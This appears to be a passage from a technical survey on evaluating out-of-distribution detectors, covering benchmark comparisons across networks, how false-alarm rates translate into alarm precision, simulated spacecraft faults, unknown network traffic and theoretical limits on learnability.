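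The network matters as much. Yang and colleagues compared their method, CORE, with 16 other detectors in five settings. The table shows the AUROC of seven of these 17 detectors, averaged over eight OOD data sets. ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance.

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
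|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3% | 77.2% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.5% | 80.8% | 73.0% | 44.8% | 83.6% |
| ASH | 80.8% | 77.4% | 83.7% | 36.8% | 53.4% |
| ComboOOD | 87.7% | 85.1% | 76.7% | 71.2% | 81.7% |
| ViM | 80.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 77.4% | 89.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised | 81.1% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| CORE | 82.1% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

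ViM's average ranges from 77.4% to 89.6%. It ranks second of the 17 detectors on Swin-B but ninth on ViT-B/16. ASH falls below chance on ViT-B/16. Yang and colleagues explain that ASH relies on most features being close to zero, as they are in many convolutional networks but not in transformers. CORE is the most consistent, although ComboOOD clearly beats it on both CIFAR-100 networks.

The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC of 44.8% on ViT-B/16 reflects the test more than the method. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues gave every detector that needs stored or summarised training data 1% of the training images, or about 13 per class. The nearest-neighbour AUROC on ViT-B/16 fell to 37.0% with 10% of the images, but rose to 77.8% with all of them. ViM barely changed, going from 77.4% to 78.1%, because it uses the training images only to estimate a subspace and a scaling constant. The nearest-neighbour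 detector also did better on a ViT-B/16 in Shin and Kim's tests, reaching 73.9% on near-OOD data and 90.7% on far-OOD data.

Testing with few training images is fair for someone who can store only a few, but it favours methods such as CORE that need only an average direction per class. With all the training data, CORE still had the highest average over the three ImageNet networks, at 87.9%, followed by the normalised Mahalanobis distance at 86.3%. The nearest-neighbour average rose from 67.1% to 81.1%, so most of its apparent weakness came from having few training images.

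### From a score to an alarm

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 gives the chance that a flagged input is OOD, because that also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD, and its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If its FPR95 is 41.5%, about what ViM averaged on BiT in Wang and colleagues' tests, it flags 585 of the 1,000 OOD inputs and 4,950 of the 99,000 ID inputs, so about 11% of flagged inputs are OOD.

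| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 585 | 415 | 1,000 |
| ID inputs | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All inputs | 5,535 | 94,465 | 100,000 |

The detector catches 585 OOD inputs and raises 4,950 false alarms, so only 585 of its 5,535 flags, or about one in ten, are right. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are OOD and f is FPR95, then

share of flags that are right = π(1 − f) / [π(1 − f) + 0.05(1 − π)]

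Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero, which would catch all 1,000 OOD inputs, would raise 4,950 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be correct. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, 57% of the original detector's flags would be correct. In the first example, the original detector reduces the share of OOD inputs among those accepted from 1% to 0.44%. Whether this is worth 4,950 false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged input, since sending a scan to a radiologist takes more effort than asking a user to take another photograph.

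Setting the threshold to accept 99.9% of ID inputs instead of 95% would reduce the false alarms to 99. But FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD inputs the detector would still catch at the stricter threshold, and two detectors with the same FPR95 can differ greatly there. These counts also assume that the ID inputs resemble the held-out ones. If a new camera doubled the share of ID inputs flagged at the 95% threshold, there would be 9,900 false alarms.

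Zhang and colleagues reverse the definition of FPR95, setting the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and measuring the rate of false alarms. Under their definition, an FPR95 of 41.5% would mean 950 catches and 41,085 false alarms, so only about one flag in 44 would be right.

The choice of threshold can change which detector is best. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on internet traffic, where a classifier identifies the type of traffic and should recognise when a type is new. They found that the best detector depended on the rejection rate. Raising that rate from 10% to 30% improved the detection of unknown traffic by up to 60%, while false detections could rise by less than 10%. Even a small rise in false detections may outweigh this gain when unknown traffic is rare. In the example above, flagging one more percentage point of the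 ID inputs adds 990 false alarms, almost as many as there are OOD inputs.

### Simulated faults and unknown network traffic

Data that arrive over time create further problems for a test. In the spacecraft simulation of Mittag and colleagues, each fault began a third of the way through a run of up to 500 steps. Comparing a detector's scores before and after the fault can mislead, because a spacecraft about to land behaves differently from one high above the ground, and scores can rise even during a landing without a fault.

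To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues treated the later part of healthy runs as if it were faulty. A detector that measures how quickly nearby paths diverge scored an AUROC of 81.2% on these nonexistent faults. They then compared each score after a real fault with a healthy score from the same time step. This lowered the detector's average AUROC from 90.1% to 53.9%, close to chance. The prediction-error detector's average fell only from 93.5% to 87.4%, so most of its success came from detecting the faults themselves.

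Detection also depends on how severe a fault is, so an AUROC means little unless we know the severity. When Mittag and colleagues changed how the spacecraft's state responded, prediction error reached an AUROC of 92.7% for the strongest change they tried, but 60.8% for the mildest.

Tests on encrypted network traffic usually leave whole applications or services out of training and use them as the unknown classes. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* describes such a test, in which the unknown traffic came from Microsoft Teams and two gaming applications.

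*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) measured how far each data flow lay from the typical features of the known applications. Training objectives meant to pull each application's flows together and push different applications apart made detection worse. Removing these objectives raised AUROC from 91.9% to 94.9% and reduced the share of unknown flows that the detector accepted from 34.1% to 25.2%. Across the networks tested, detection was worse when the known classes were better separated (correlation −0.88). A likely reason is that such training also pulls unknown flows towards one of the known applications.

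Classifier confidence can also fail to detect unfamiliar network traffic. *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (2026) held out one service at a time from traffic on anonymous networks. On Tor, the classifier was somewhat less confident about unknown services than about known ones. On Freenet, the two sets of confidence scores overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them. The paper attributes this to unknown services often behaving much like known ones, which makes them comparable to near-OOD images.

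### Why good results may not carry over to unknown data

A larger test set makes a result more precise, but only for inputs from the same source. The standard error of FPR95 on a data set with n OOD images is at most 1/(2√n), which is just under 2 percentage points for the 655 images of *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Yet the best FPR95 for EVA02-L was 5.8% on OpenImage-O and 65.0% on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a difference of 59 points. The choice of data set matters far more than sampling error within it, and no formula gives the error for that choice. As Bitterwolf and colleagues note, nobody can draw a random sample of everything a system might encounter.

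Zhen Fang and others studied the problem formally in 2022. In an extended version of that work, Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examines when a system can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID examples alone. Roughly, detection is learnable if some training procedure satisfies

average error after n examples − lowest possible error ≤ ε(n)

for every pair of ID and OOD sources under consideration, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. Fang derives a condition that must hold for this to be possible, and then proves that in several settings it is impossible.

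A detector that works best for one kind of OOD input can fail on another. Suppose ID inputs are A, B, C or D, each equally often, and half of all inputs are OOD. In one world every OOD input looks like A, and in another every OOD input looks like D. The best detector for the first world flags only A. It wrongly flags a quarter of the ID inputs, so its overall error is 12.5%. In the second world, the same detector also misses every OOD input, so its error is 62.5%. Flagging both A and D gives an error of 25% in either world, twice the lowest possible. More ID training data can't help, because the ID inputs are the same in both worlds.

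The difficulty disappears if OOD inputs never look like A, B, C or D, because a detector can then learn the four familiar inputs and flag everything else. Fang notes that the conditions behind some of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in some practical settings. Photographs are harder, even when the sources do not overlap, because no training set contains every possible photograph of a dog, so detection still depends on an assumption about which new images count as familiar.

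Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability. Fang's version requires one rate of improvement for all sources. In the non-uniform version, the number of examples needed can vary from case to case, and several of the negative results become positive. The drawback for users is that a detector may be learnable in this sense even though no single sample size is known in advance to be enough.

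An experiment in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* indicates how much it helps to know what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Eight models that compare images with written labels flagged an image as unfamiliar if it matched a list of other labels better than the names of the known classes. The average FPR95 was 58.6% when a language model wrote the list, naming close relatives of each known class, and 13.8% when the list contained the actual names of the unfamiliar classes in the test. The models could already distinguish most of these images from the known classes, but only when given the right labels.
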